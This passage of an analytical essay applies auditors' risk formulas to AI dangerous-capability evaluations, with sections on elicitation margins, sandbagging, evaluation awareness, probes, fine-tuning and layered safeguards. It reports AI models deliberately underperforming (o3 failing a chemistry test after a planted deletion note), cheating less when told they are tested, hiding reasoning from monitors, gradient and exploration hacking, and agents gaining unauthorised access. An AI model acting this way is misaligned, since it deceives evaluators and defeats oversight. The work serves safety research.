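A wide margin makes misses rare, but it also triggers an alarm for about two-thirds of models that are ten points below the threshold. A developer might accept this if an alarm leads to a more thorough test. If an alarm means cancelling the release, the developer will be under pressure to shrink the margin.

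In the water company example, the detection risk was 20%. If instead every model with the capability is exactly at the threshold and the developer uses no margin, the detection risk is 89%, and the product of the three risks rises from 3% to about 13%. If harmless models never trigger the alarm, the posterior risk is about 14%, compared with 15% before the test. The clean result therefore provides almost no reassurance.

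### What would justify the distribution

The mean of 10 and standard deviation of 8 are invented, and the detection risk depends heavily on them. With a margin of 23 points, a standard deviation of 12 would raise the miss rate from 5% to 14%. A mean of 20, with the standard deviation still at 8, would raise it from 5% to 35%.

To justify real numbers, a developer would need a record of how far its usual methods have understated capabilities in the past. It could test a series of models with those methods, give a stronger team several months to improve the scores on the same tasks, and record each difference. The models and tasks would have to resemble the ones being evaluated. Positive controls would also help, because they would show how much of a known capability the usual methods bring out.

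The published experiments are too few and too varied to serve as that record. A token budget that is far too small for mathematics can be ample for medical questions. Gundlach and colleagues note that an improvement from 94% to 95% often represents a larger gain in ability than a one-point improvement in the middle of the scale. The same margin might therefore be too wide for one threshold and too narrow for another.

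The normal distribution may also be the wrong shape. The gap of 66 points found with better scaffolding for GPT-4 Turbo is seven standard deviations above the mean in the example. Under a normal distribution, a gap that large should occur about once in a trillion evaluations. A more plausible distribution has mostly modest gaps and a few very large ones, where the first testers left out something essential. Those few very large gaps matter most to a developer who wants a miss rate of 5%.

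Even a long record would measure only the gap between a weaker method and a stronger one. McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound because they used one simple scaffold and left out more elaborate search strategies.

### Margins in practice

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers who sign the code to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for under-elicitation, later improvements in capability and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Developers must describe the margin in their reports to the EU's AI Office, but the code doesn't specify how large it should be.

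Evaluators must be at least as good at elicitation as the attackers in the risk scenario, and their tools and scaffolding must at least match those that ordinary users are likely to have. They also need enough computing power for long runs and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower the scores.

Developers have also described margins in words. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model could keep the existing safeguards only if it tested "sufficiently far below" the capability thresholds. This meant Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements, which are ways to improve a finished model. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. The rule rightly put the burden of proof on the company, but people could still disagree about how far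 below was sufficient. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page describes the new version as built around safety roadmaps and reports that quantify risk across its deployed models.

Developers' accounts of their elicitation can be hard to turn into an estimate of how much capability they missed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported with what the EU code requires. It records practices such as flexible token limits in cyber evaluations, which are evidence of effort but don't measure what the developer missed. Stelling and colleagues gave one company half marks for a framework that lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use, but the company presented no evidence that these would match real attackers' efforts.

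### Gains after release

A margin also has to cover methods invented after the evaluation. Evaluators may have days with a model, whereas attackers can work on it for as long as it is available and use any improvements that legitimate users publish. An attack can also become practical because it becomes cheaper. If a better scaffold cut costs a hundredfold, as in Gundlach and colleagues' strongest cases, an attack that cost $100,000 in model use at release would cost $1,000. They estimate that falling prices alone would take about two years to have the same effect.

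One response is to express the margin in time. In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report*, METR extrapolated the trend in time horizons aggressively over the following six months and judged that further development would pose low risk if trends held. It couldn't rule out a sudden break in the trend, and it relied partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation. But a margin in time shows when the conclusion expires.

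The developer can then repeat the evaluation. The EU code calls for lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that can include changes in its inference compute or tools. If a later test finds the capability, a developer that controls access can add safeguards or withdraw the model. Published weights can't be recalled, so a developer that releases them needs an original margin large enough to cover every later improvement.

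### Can strong elicitation make the gap small?

METR's February 2026 experiment is good evidence that a competent evaluator may have little left to gain from a better scaffold. It tested sceptics' suspicion that METR's general-purpose scaffolds held models back compared with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products on which Anthropic and OpenAI had spent much more effort. METR measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and of GPT-5 in Codex, then repeatedly resampled the results to see how often each product beat its own scaffold. Claude Code did so in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code hardly changed its time horizon.

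There are other reasons for optimism. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gained less than older ones from being run several times in parallel, and sometimes did worse that way than in one long attempt. Barnett and Thiergart allow that future models may need less scaffolding because they will be better at acting independently. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly 100% of the time on its longest narrow cyber tasks, even with the 2.5-million cap. Weak elicitation can't hide much on tasks that a model almost always completes, but these tasks had become too easy to show the limits of the two models' abilities.

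But METR's result covers only two models and one kind of work. METR notes that people mostly use the commercial products interactively, whereas its test gave the models no human help. METR also compared scaffolds that were all reasonably good, and didn't test whether fine-tuning would have raised the scores.

Barnett and Thiergart think the problem is more fundamental, because evaluators have no principled way to know when they have elicited everything a model can do. A model might fail at every component of a dangerous task and still learn the missing pieces from material that an attacker puts in its prompt. AISI is developing a practical test in which evaluators keep raising the token budget until the model stops solving new tasks. That wouldn't satisfy Barnett and Thiergart, because another technique might still work after more tokens have stopped helping.

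But a developer can estimate the detection risk for one threat pathway without bounding every possible elicitation method. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that, for misuse, only the capabilities that people can elicit matter. In the water company example, the attacker has an ordinary account and one year. Evaluators with a helpful-only model, fine-tuning and a much larger budget should usually elicit more capability from the model than that attacker can. They could defend a rough estimate of the gap for that pathway if they stated the attacker's assumed skill and budget.

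The estimate would be much weaker for a government that had stolen the weights, because evaluators may have no advantage over it and can't easily find out what it can do. It would be weakest for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit, or hide them from the evaluators.

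## What if the model underperforms on purpose?

Running more tests hardly helps if a model hides a capability whenever it recognises a test. If 10% of capable models did this and the evaluation nearly always missed them, it would overlook about one capable model in ten even if it caught all the others. Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that frontier models often recognise tests, but not how often they underperform as a result. The most promising remedy is to train the model on the task before testing it, though this works best when evaluators already have a correct solution to train it on.

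### What causes the underperformance

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. This awareness makes sandbagging possible, but a model can recognise a test and still do its best.

Sometimes people cause the underperformance, as when a user tells a model to do badly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that a dishonest developer could train a model to fail dangerous capability tests, and that a careful developer could do so by accident. For example, a developer might try to erase dangerous knowledge but only suppress it, or might train a model to stop openly refusing, only for it to quietly give worse answers.

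A model can also underperform without such training or instruction. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test and a hidden note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Because the testers planted the note, the experiment shows that o3 could sandbag when it had a reason to, but it doesn't measure how often o3 would do so in an ordinary evaluation.

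A model that does equally badly for everyone is not much use to an attacker. The danger to the water company is a model that fails for the evaluators and then succeeds for an attacker with an ordinary account. Such a model's behaviour has to depend on some difference between the test and the attack.

### How auditors think about fraud

Auditors distinguish errors from fraud, which is intentional. IFAC warns that fraud may involve "sophisticated and carefully organized schemes designed to conceal it", so procedures that usually work may fail. If a manager and a customer collude to forge a letter confirming a debt, an auditor who writes to the customer will get a convincing false answer, no matter how many times they write.

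*International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 240* (2026), a draft from Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, states that auditors are more likely to miss a material misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error. The risk is higher when managers commit the fraud than when other employees do, because managers can often manipulate the records or override the controls. Auditors must also remember that procedures that work for finding errors may not work for finding fraud.

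The auditors' formula has no separate factor for fraud. Detection risk covers misstatements from both fraud and error, so a single number averages over the two. Auditors look for conditions that make fraud more likely, which IAASA groups into incentives or pressures, opportunities, and attitudes that would justify the act. An AI evaluator could look for similar conditions. In the o3 experiment, the note provided an incentive, and the model had an opportunity because it could submit any answers.

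An evaluator with full access to a model can investigate it in ways that an auditor cannot investigate a finance director. The evaluator can inspect the model's internal activity, run it thousands of times and retrain it, whereas auditors, as IFAC notes, have no special legal powers, such as a power of search. But an auditor who distrusts a company's records can check them with its bank. Evaluators have no equivalent outside source, because nearly all the evidence about what a model can do comes from the model's own behaviour.

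### Splitting detection risk in two

Evaluators can avoid averaging over very different cases by estimating two miss rates. Let DR_h be the miss rate for a capable model that doesn't sandbag, DR_s the miss rate for one that does, and s the probability that a capable model sandbags. Then

DR = (1 − s) × DR_h + s × DR_s

Suppose s is 0.10, DR_h is 0.20 as in the water company example, and DR_s is 0.95. Detection risk is 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.95, or 0.275. If the evaluators run enough extra tests to cut DR_h to 0.01, detection risk falls only to 0.104. Even if they never missed a dangerous capability in an honest model, it would still be 0.095. An elicitation method that can't bring out a capability also keeps detection risk above some minimum, but in that case the evaluators can look for a better method without the model's behaviour changing in response.

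The extra tests also raise the share of sandbagging models among the capable models that still pass, from about a third to 91%.

The table shows detection risk for three values of s. In the last column, the evaluators have also found a way to bring out most hidden capabilities:

| Probability of sandbagging (s) | DR_h 20%, DR_s 95% | DR_h 1%, DR_s 95% | DR_h 1%, DR_s 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.8% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
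| 10% | 27.5% | 10.4% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 48.0% | 10.5% |

With s at 10% and the original tests, the product of the three risks for the water company rises from 3% to 4.1%, and the posterior risk rises from 3.9% to 5.3%. These increases may not change any decisions. A developer who has tested thoroughly and ignores sandbagging makes a much larger relative error. With DR_h at 1%, this developer would calculate a posterior risk of 0.2%, when the true figure is 2.1%.

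### Why s has to be about capable models

Detection risk is the chance of missing a capability that exists, so s must be the chance of sandbagging among models that have the capability (strictly, among those whose safeguards would also fail). A model that can't attack a control network has no such ability to conceal when it is tested for it.

Of the 1,000 releases in the water company example, 300 have the capability. If 30 of those would sandbag, s is 10%. Dividing by all 1,000 releases instead would give 3%. With DR_h at 1% and DR_s at 95%, that mistake would lower the estimate of detection risk from 10.4% to 3.8%. A developer could easily make it by pointing out that none of its past models sandbagged, when most of those models were too weak to have a dangerous capability to hide.

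The probability of sandbagging may also rise with capability. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of six models, reports that the ability to recognise tests appears to grow with model size, which suggests one reason. When models are honest, evaluators are more likely to catch the ones furthest over the threshold, but more sandbagging among those models would weaken this reassurance. Suppose evaluators miss only 5% of honest models far over the threshold. If 40% of the models this far over the threshold sandbag, and evaluators miss 95% of the sandbaggers, the miss rate for the whole group rises from 5% to 41%.

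### How often models recognise tests

Researchers had evidence of evaluation awareness before 2026. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly identified tests of its alignment and often understood exactly what they were for. O'Brien cites later results from the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Evaluators who rely on a model to say when it recognizes a test will therefore usually miss that awareness.

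If a sandbagging model recognised 80% of test tasks and did its best on the others, evaluators could catch it by using many different tasks. Its chance of recognising every task would be 11% for ten tasks and about 1% for twenty, if recognising one task didn't make it more likely to recognise another. But tasks in the same evaluation often look alike, so a model that recognises one may recognise them all.

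Measurements of whether a model can recognise tests depend on the method. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell evaluation transcripts from transcripts of real use. The choice of model used to produce the real-use transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the measurements and could change which models ranked highest. A prompt that worked well for measuring one model's awareness could do little better than chance on another, so an evaluator who borrows a prompt from an earlier study could wrongly conclude that a new model can't recognise tests.

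Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does, which is closer to sandbagging. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) summarises the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. An automated investigator reviewed transcripts of behavioural tests, using tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the evidence connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

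These figures can't be used as s because the tests were about how the model chooses to behave, and awareness could lead it to try harder or to be more careful. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. That objection seems right, and the formula requires that measurement.

### How often they underperform

Some evidence suggests that a recent model behaves differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in a staged environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

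peralice calls these findings very tentative, and they came from an experiment that took a couple of days and used one obvious cue. The experiment also measured cheating, not ability. It still makes it harder to assume that a model which acts one way in a test will act the same way elsewhere.

Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1. This is mildly reassuring, but how much it is worth depends on how often the monitoring would detect sandbagging. In the same document, Anthropic reports that the model was among the most capable it had tested at controlling the contents of its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's August risk report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

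None of these results justifies a particular value of s. The o3 experiment is a reason not to set it at zero, and Anthropic's monitoring is some reason not to set it very high. A developer could defend either 1% or 20%, but the resulting detection risks would be very different.

### An experiment on catching it

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well evaluators can detect sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on tests unless a hidden signal was present. The researchers used the signal to confirm that these two models still had the ability. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging without knowing how the red team had made them.

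The red team made the task difficult by training the sandbagging models to imitate a genuinely weaker model, and by giving some of the harmless ones odd habits that might arouse suspicion. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to sixteen correct solutions. The table shows how likely the blue team thought it was that each model was sandbagging:

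| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with odd phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In each phase it missed one of the two sandbagging models. It wrongly accused all three harmless models of sandbagging in the first phase and two of them in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The researchers think the blue team probably exaggerated its probabilities, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagging model and no more than 50% for a harmless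 one.

Reading transcripts misled the team in both directions. The team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's mistakes, which looked like those of an ordinary weak model. But an automated transcript reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as suspiciously close to 50%. The team also became suspicious of Yew because it expected a larger model to do better, but Yew was a copy of a model the team already knew to be harmless, with extra layers that did nothing.

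Prompting wasn't much more useful. Even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised the scores of harmless models, and Cedar improved less than some harmless models. The blue team had done better in a practice game with simpler models. It caught one of the two sandbagging models from transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no harmless ones.

False alarms are a bigger problem when sandbagging is rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 models sandbag, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 20% of the rest. The detector will flag 24 sandbagging models and 194 others. A developer who sees that most alarms are false may start to ignore them.

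### Training the hidden ability back out

The most successful method was to train the model repeatedly on a single correct solution to a task from the evaluation, then test the model again. This raised Cedar's scores at least as much as the hidden signal did. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges, but the researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points.

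The training had to use the right task. Training on one kind of task restored Cedar's performance on most others, but wouldn't reliably do the same for a model like Oak, which sandbagged selectively. Training the models not to refuse requests had no effect on either.

The method also raised some harmless models' scores. Baobab's rose by 10 points on the science test. Sometimes the training taught models the answer. Most models became almost unbeatable at noughts and crosses because their opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the winning moves from the example. Oak gained about 35 points, far more than the 13 that the hidden signal unlocked. A large improvement is therefore weak evidence that a model was underperforming on purpose.

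For the audit formula, though, evaluators only need to know whether a model exceeds the threshold; they don't have to prove that it was sandbagging. If training on one example raises the score above the threshold, a determined attacker with access to training might be able to do the same, whatever caused the earlier low score. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, even though it is less reliable for detecting it.

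The game had only two sandbagging models, both made from the same base model, and one blue team. A training method that fails 78% of the time would still succeed on both models about one time in twenty. Taylor and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to restore than ones that sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning. On the other hand, a model that had to reason its way to underperforming, as these did not, might reveal the sandbagging in what it writes.

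### Reading the model's internal activity

Because a model's answers can be misleading, evaluators would like to look inside the model for signs of sandbagging. One tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes as it processes text. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

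That shows the models process the two kinds of prompt differently, but the probe is still some way from being usable as an alarm. If its scores for each kind of prompt followed bell curves of equal width, a probe that was right on 70% of pairs would catch only about 18% of test prompts when set to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary ones. Even a probe that recognised every test prompt wouldn't show that the model was underperforming.

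The blue team in the auditing game used probes trained to recognise deception. The probes gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many tasks, which made them arguably the best method of the first phase. But the odd phrasing of Baobab and Oak caused false positives, and the final-layer probe for Oak didn't work. The team had no good way to tell which results to believe, so it gave little weight to the correct warning about Cedar.

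Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that directly inspect models' internal activity, because models may do more of their thinking unseen. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has similarly found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has therefore shifted towards research that can help with safety soon.

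The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops. For now, a clean internal inspection may be a reason to lower s somewhat, but evaluators have no established error rate for working out how much.

### Can fine-tuning make capability tests trustworthy?

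Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, argued that sandbagging needn't ruin capability tests if evaluators fine-tune the model on the task first. Without fine-tuning, a model that detects a test can tailor its answers. Hubinger thought evaluators couldn't rely on fooling an advanced model, because a cautious one could treat everything as a test until it had very strong evidence otherwise.

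Fine-tuning a model on correct answers penalises wrong ones, so it should remove a habit of failing on purpose. To keep the habit, the model would have to influence how training changes its own weights, which Hubinger calls gradient hacking. This seems to require a very detailed understanding of its own workings. Hubinger therefore expected that evaluators could trust tests that use fine-tuning until models were well into the superhuman range, with possible exceptions for models that can edit their own weights or store commitments in a database.

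Hubinger was less confident about reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training rewards the successful ones. Evaluators need this method when they can recognise a good solution but can't produce one. A model could defeat it by never making a successful attempt, which is called exploration hacking, because training would have nothing to reward. Evaluators can make exploration hacking harder by first training the model on weaker human solutions, so that it already produces some successes, but this requires people who can write those solutions.

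Taylor and colleagues' results support Hubinger's argument about training on correct answers, although their models weren't trying to resist. Barnett and Thiergart raise the more practical doubt that evaluators may have no correct examples to train on. Evaluators can write demonstrations of known ways to break into a water company's network, so they can reasonably hope for a low DR_s there. But for a threshold like Anthropic's CB-2, which concerns developing new weapons, nobody may have a safe and correct example of the full task. Evaluators would then have to train on parts of the task or use reinforcement learning, and selective sandbagging or exploration hacking could survive.

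### Setting a target without knowing s

A developer who can't estimate s can work backwards from a target detection risk, as auditors do, to find the largest s that would meet it. Suppose its tests miss dangerous capabilities 1% of the time in honest models and 95% of the time in sandbagging models. To keep detection risk to 20% or less, s must be at most 20%. For a target of 5%, s can be at most about 4%, which would be very hard to justify with the current evidence.

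If fine-tuning cut DR_s to 20%, however, the developer would meet the 20% target even if every capable model sandbagged. Lowering DR_s is therefore more useful than arguing about s. Evaluators can measure progress by secretly including models trained to sandbag among the ones they test. To conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate was below 20%, they would need to bring out the hidden ability in 14 out of 14 independent cases. That result would apply only to models trained to underperform, and the miss rate could be higher for a model that underperformed without being deliberately trained to.

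## Can inherent risk and control risk be estimated?

A developer can measure parts of control risk by attacking its own safeguards, but its figure for inherent risk will rest mostly on judgement. An auditor assessing a company's inventory can consult last year's audit and compare the company with hundreds of similar ones. The developer in the water company example has no comparable evidence for its 30% estimate. Each frontier model is new and differs from its predecessors mainly in capability, which is what the estimate concerns.

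### Trends in capability

The developer could start from the trend in model capabilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to put a quick upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR would have needed more hard tasks to establish a bound. METR noted that the results, along with a little extra evidence from Anthropic, were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

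That is a sensible use of a trend, but anyone filling in the audit formula could count the same evidence twice. If the trend is used to estimate inherent risk, and evaluators also rely on it to interpret an ambiguous test as showing no dangerous capability, it lowers two of the three factors.

Trends are also imprecise. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports METR's estimate that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If a threshold were set at 24 hours, and we treat the interval roughly as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the model exceeds the threshold is about 20% with the curve centred on 16 hours, and about 40% with it centred on the middle of the interval. Using these as the inherent risk in the water company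 example gives a posterior risk of 2.4% or about 6%. A forecast for the next model would be less certain, because METR had already tested this one. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that capabilities might change suddenly with scale, in which case the trend would fail when the developer needed it.

### The record of earlier models

The developer's own history is a second source of estimates. A common rule of thumb for estimating a probability from a track record is to add one to the number of failures, add two to the number of trials, and divide the first result by the second. If ten earlier models all stayed below the threshold, the rule gives a probability of 1/12, or about 8%, that the eleventh will reach it.

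The rule assumes that the next model is a random draw from the same pool as the others, but it isn't, because capabilities can grow from one model to the next. Similarly, a child who measured under five feet on each of the last ten birthdays will probably still pass five feet one day. Also, if the old evaluations had a blind spot, some of the ten models with clean results may have had the dangerous capability.

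Public use provides evidence that doesn't depend on the tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) cites weeks of public deployment without major incidents as one reason for METR's confidence about Claude Opus 4.6. This evidence arrives after the release decision, and it is weaker for rare kinds of misuse, because a few weeks without incidents may only mean that nobody tried. But it can help with the next model, because if a model at one level of ability has been in public use for months without trouble, the developer can concentrate on what the new model adds.

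### Asking people

Experts can consider all the evidence together, including the trend, the record and what they know about the training, but it is hard to tell whether their probabilities are reliable. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a year we can check whether it rained on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Few models have crossed a dangerous capability threshold, and people can dispute whether a given model has, so we have almost no outcomes against which to check experts' forecasts of threshold crossings.

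Surveys of a developer's own staff have the same weakness and some others. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a survey about how staff used its models as evidence that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In May, METR (2026) found that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was too small, and the questions were too coarse and had framing problems. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including METR's own evaluations, indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research and development in key domains.

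None of these sources justifies a figure as precise as 30%. A developer could more honestly give a range, and the consequences of a wide range depend on which kind of residual risk it reports. The table keeps control risk at 0.50 and detection risk at 0.20:

| Inherent risk | Product | Posterior risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 0.30 | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.60 | 6.0% | 11.5% |
| 0.90 | 9.0% | 32.1% |
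| 1.00 | 10.0% | 50.0% |

If the developer's experts disagree about whether inherent risk is 10% or 60%, the product varies by a factor of six and the posterior risk by a factor of more than ten.

### Why one is not a safe default

A cautious AI developer that can't estimate inherent risk might follow auditors' practice and set it at one, because no one could then accuse the developer of assuming there is no hazard.

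In the water company example, that would mean that all 1,000 models have the capability. The evaluation misses it in 200 of them, and the safeguards would fail in 100 of those 200. The product rises from 0.03 to 0.10, but this more cautious figure still understates the risk after a clean result. Only the 200 missed models get a clean result, so the posterior risk is 100/200, or 0.50, which is the same as the control risk. A developer who is already certain that the model has the capability learns nothing from a test that fails to find it, so the remaining risk depends only on whether the safeguards hold.

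More testing wouldn't change this. A detection risk of 1% would lower the product to 0.5% but leave the posterior risk at 50%. So the default makes auditors test more, but it isn't conservative for a developer who publishes the product as the risk that remains.

A developer can reasonably act as if the model had the capability, much as Anthropic did with its biology filters on Fable 5. But it should then base its case on the safeguards and not cite the clean evaluation result as a second reason for confidence.

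### Guns at Kansas City airport

Kinney doubted that anyone could estimate inherent risk and control risk separately, and illustrated the problem with gun screening at Kansas City International Airport. We could ask a screener how likely it is that a departing plane has at least one gun on board. Or we could ask how many passengers would carry guns if there were no screening, and how many of those guns the screening would catch. Kinney expected the screener to answer the second request with "How should I know?" The screener has never seen passengers board without screening. Passengers also change their behavior because they expect to be screened, so the number of guns found at the checkpoint doesn't show how many people would bring without it. And the X-ray machine both detects guns and deters people from bringing them, and these two effects are hard to separate.

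Instead of separate estimates, Kinney preferred a single joint assessment of the risk that a material error arises and gets past the company's controls. The auditor then doesn't have to estimate inherent risk and control risk, which nobody has observed separately, or decide whether multiplying them is valid. The American standard already allowed a joint assessment, and Kinney had argued for it while the standard-setters were drafting the rule.

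The analogy only partly fits frontier models. Unlike the screener, evaluators can test a model without its safeguards, by using a helpful-only version. But attackers, like the passengers, may change their behavior if they expect a filter. They may disguise a request, use another company's model or give up, so a log of blocked requests doesn't show what would happen without the filter. The log may not even show that the filter works. Kinney warned that employees at a badly run company may record controls as catching errors that weren't errors. Similarly, a filter may log thousands of blocked requests that were harmless.

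For the water company, the joint question would be, "How likely is it that an outsider could get usable help with this attack from the product as released?" An answer of 15%, multiplied by the detection risk of 20%, gives the same 3% as before. But the joint figure isn't always enough to calculate the posterior risk. If evaluators test the model with its safeguards off, the posterior risk also depends on which inherent risk and control risk combine to give the 15%. At one extreme, the model has a 15% chance of having the capability and the safeguards are sure to fail, so the posterior risk is 3.4%. At the other, the model certainly has the capability and the safeguards have a 15% chance of failing, so the posterior risk is 15%. If evaluators instead test the finished product, and working safeguards always produce a clean result, the posterior risk is 3.4% for any combination.

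Inherent risk and control risk are therefore best assessed together when the finished product is tested, but tests of a helpful-only model require separate estimates. Both approaches still require judgement. An airport screener may have heard of guns being found on planes, but a developer has no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate how often frontier models cause them.

### How to test a safeguard

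Auditors check whether a control's design would catch an error and whether anyone operated it throughout the year. Both checks are useful for AI safeguards.

To test a filter's design, red-teamers attack it in as many ways as they can, and the developer records how often they get through. To test a system that monitors AI agents, testers can plant harmful actions in the records and count how many the system flags. These tests produce measured failure rates, which no one has for inherent risk.

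The tests usually measure the success rate of a single attempt, while control risk covers a determined attacker's attempts over a whole year, so the rates still need converting. If a filter fails against 1% of attack methods, and the methods succeed or fail independently, an attacker who tries 69 of them has about a 50% chance of finding one that works. A filter that stops 99% of attacks is therefore consistent with the 50% control risk in the water company example. Whether 69 attempts is realistic depends on the attacker's patience and on whether the developer bans the account first.

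A test of design won't reveal that a safeguard was switched off. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier. The discovery retroactively worsened the company's risk assessment for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another lapse that Anthropic disclosed in the same report, in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and without restrictions.

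Such lapses can easily outweigh a filter's measured failure rate. If a determined attacker would defeat a filter 10% of the time, and there is also a 10% chance that it isn't running on the route the attacker uses, control risk is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10, or 19%. Halving the filter's own failure rate would only bring this down to 14.5%. The developer would do better to make sure the filter is always running, which would bring it down to 10%.

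### Layers that share a weakness

Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. Anthropic's August report describes automated monitoring that reviews its agents' activity afterwards, and measures that can block an action, including classifiers, code reviews and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach). As with Dung and Mai's ten safety techniques, multiplying the safeguards' failure rates is valid only if the safeguards fail independently.

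Safeguards may not fail independently, as the Morse code requests described in the *Singapore Consensus* suggest. A model's refusal training and a separate filter's training may both have used requests in ordinary language, so an unusual encoding could get past both. Suppose each layer fails against 10% of attacks. If the failures were independent, 1% of attacks would get past both layers. But suppose 8% of attacks exploit a weakness that the layers share, and the layers fail independently against the rest. Then just over 8% of attacks would get past both, and adding a third layer with the same weakness would barely reduce that figure.

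The layers can also share a weakness because they share a model. Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search its records for cases where Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and later used Claude to review flagged transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) discloses that the first search missed a set of relevant transcripts, which the company found only while gathering material for METR. A shared weakness may not have caused that miss. But if a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer doesn't want, a monitor built from the same model may be misaligned too.

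Developers should therefore attack all the layers together and report how often an attack gets through all of them. If they can test only one layer at a time, they should report the lowest failure rate of any single layer, which is the Fréchet upper bound on how often all the layers fail together.

### What METR made of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's August risk report is an example of how a developer uses evidence like this. One of its threat models is "misalignment in high-stakes settings", where the danger comes from the model itself rather than an outside attacker. Anthropic bases the assessment on eight claims, several of which correspond loosely to parts of the audit formula.

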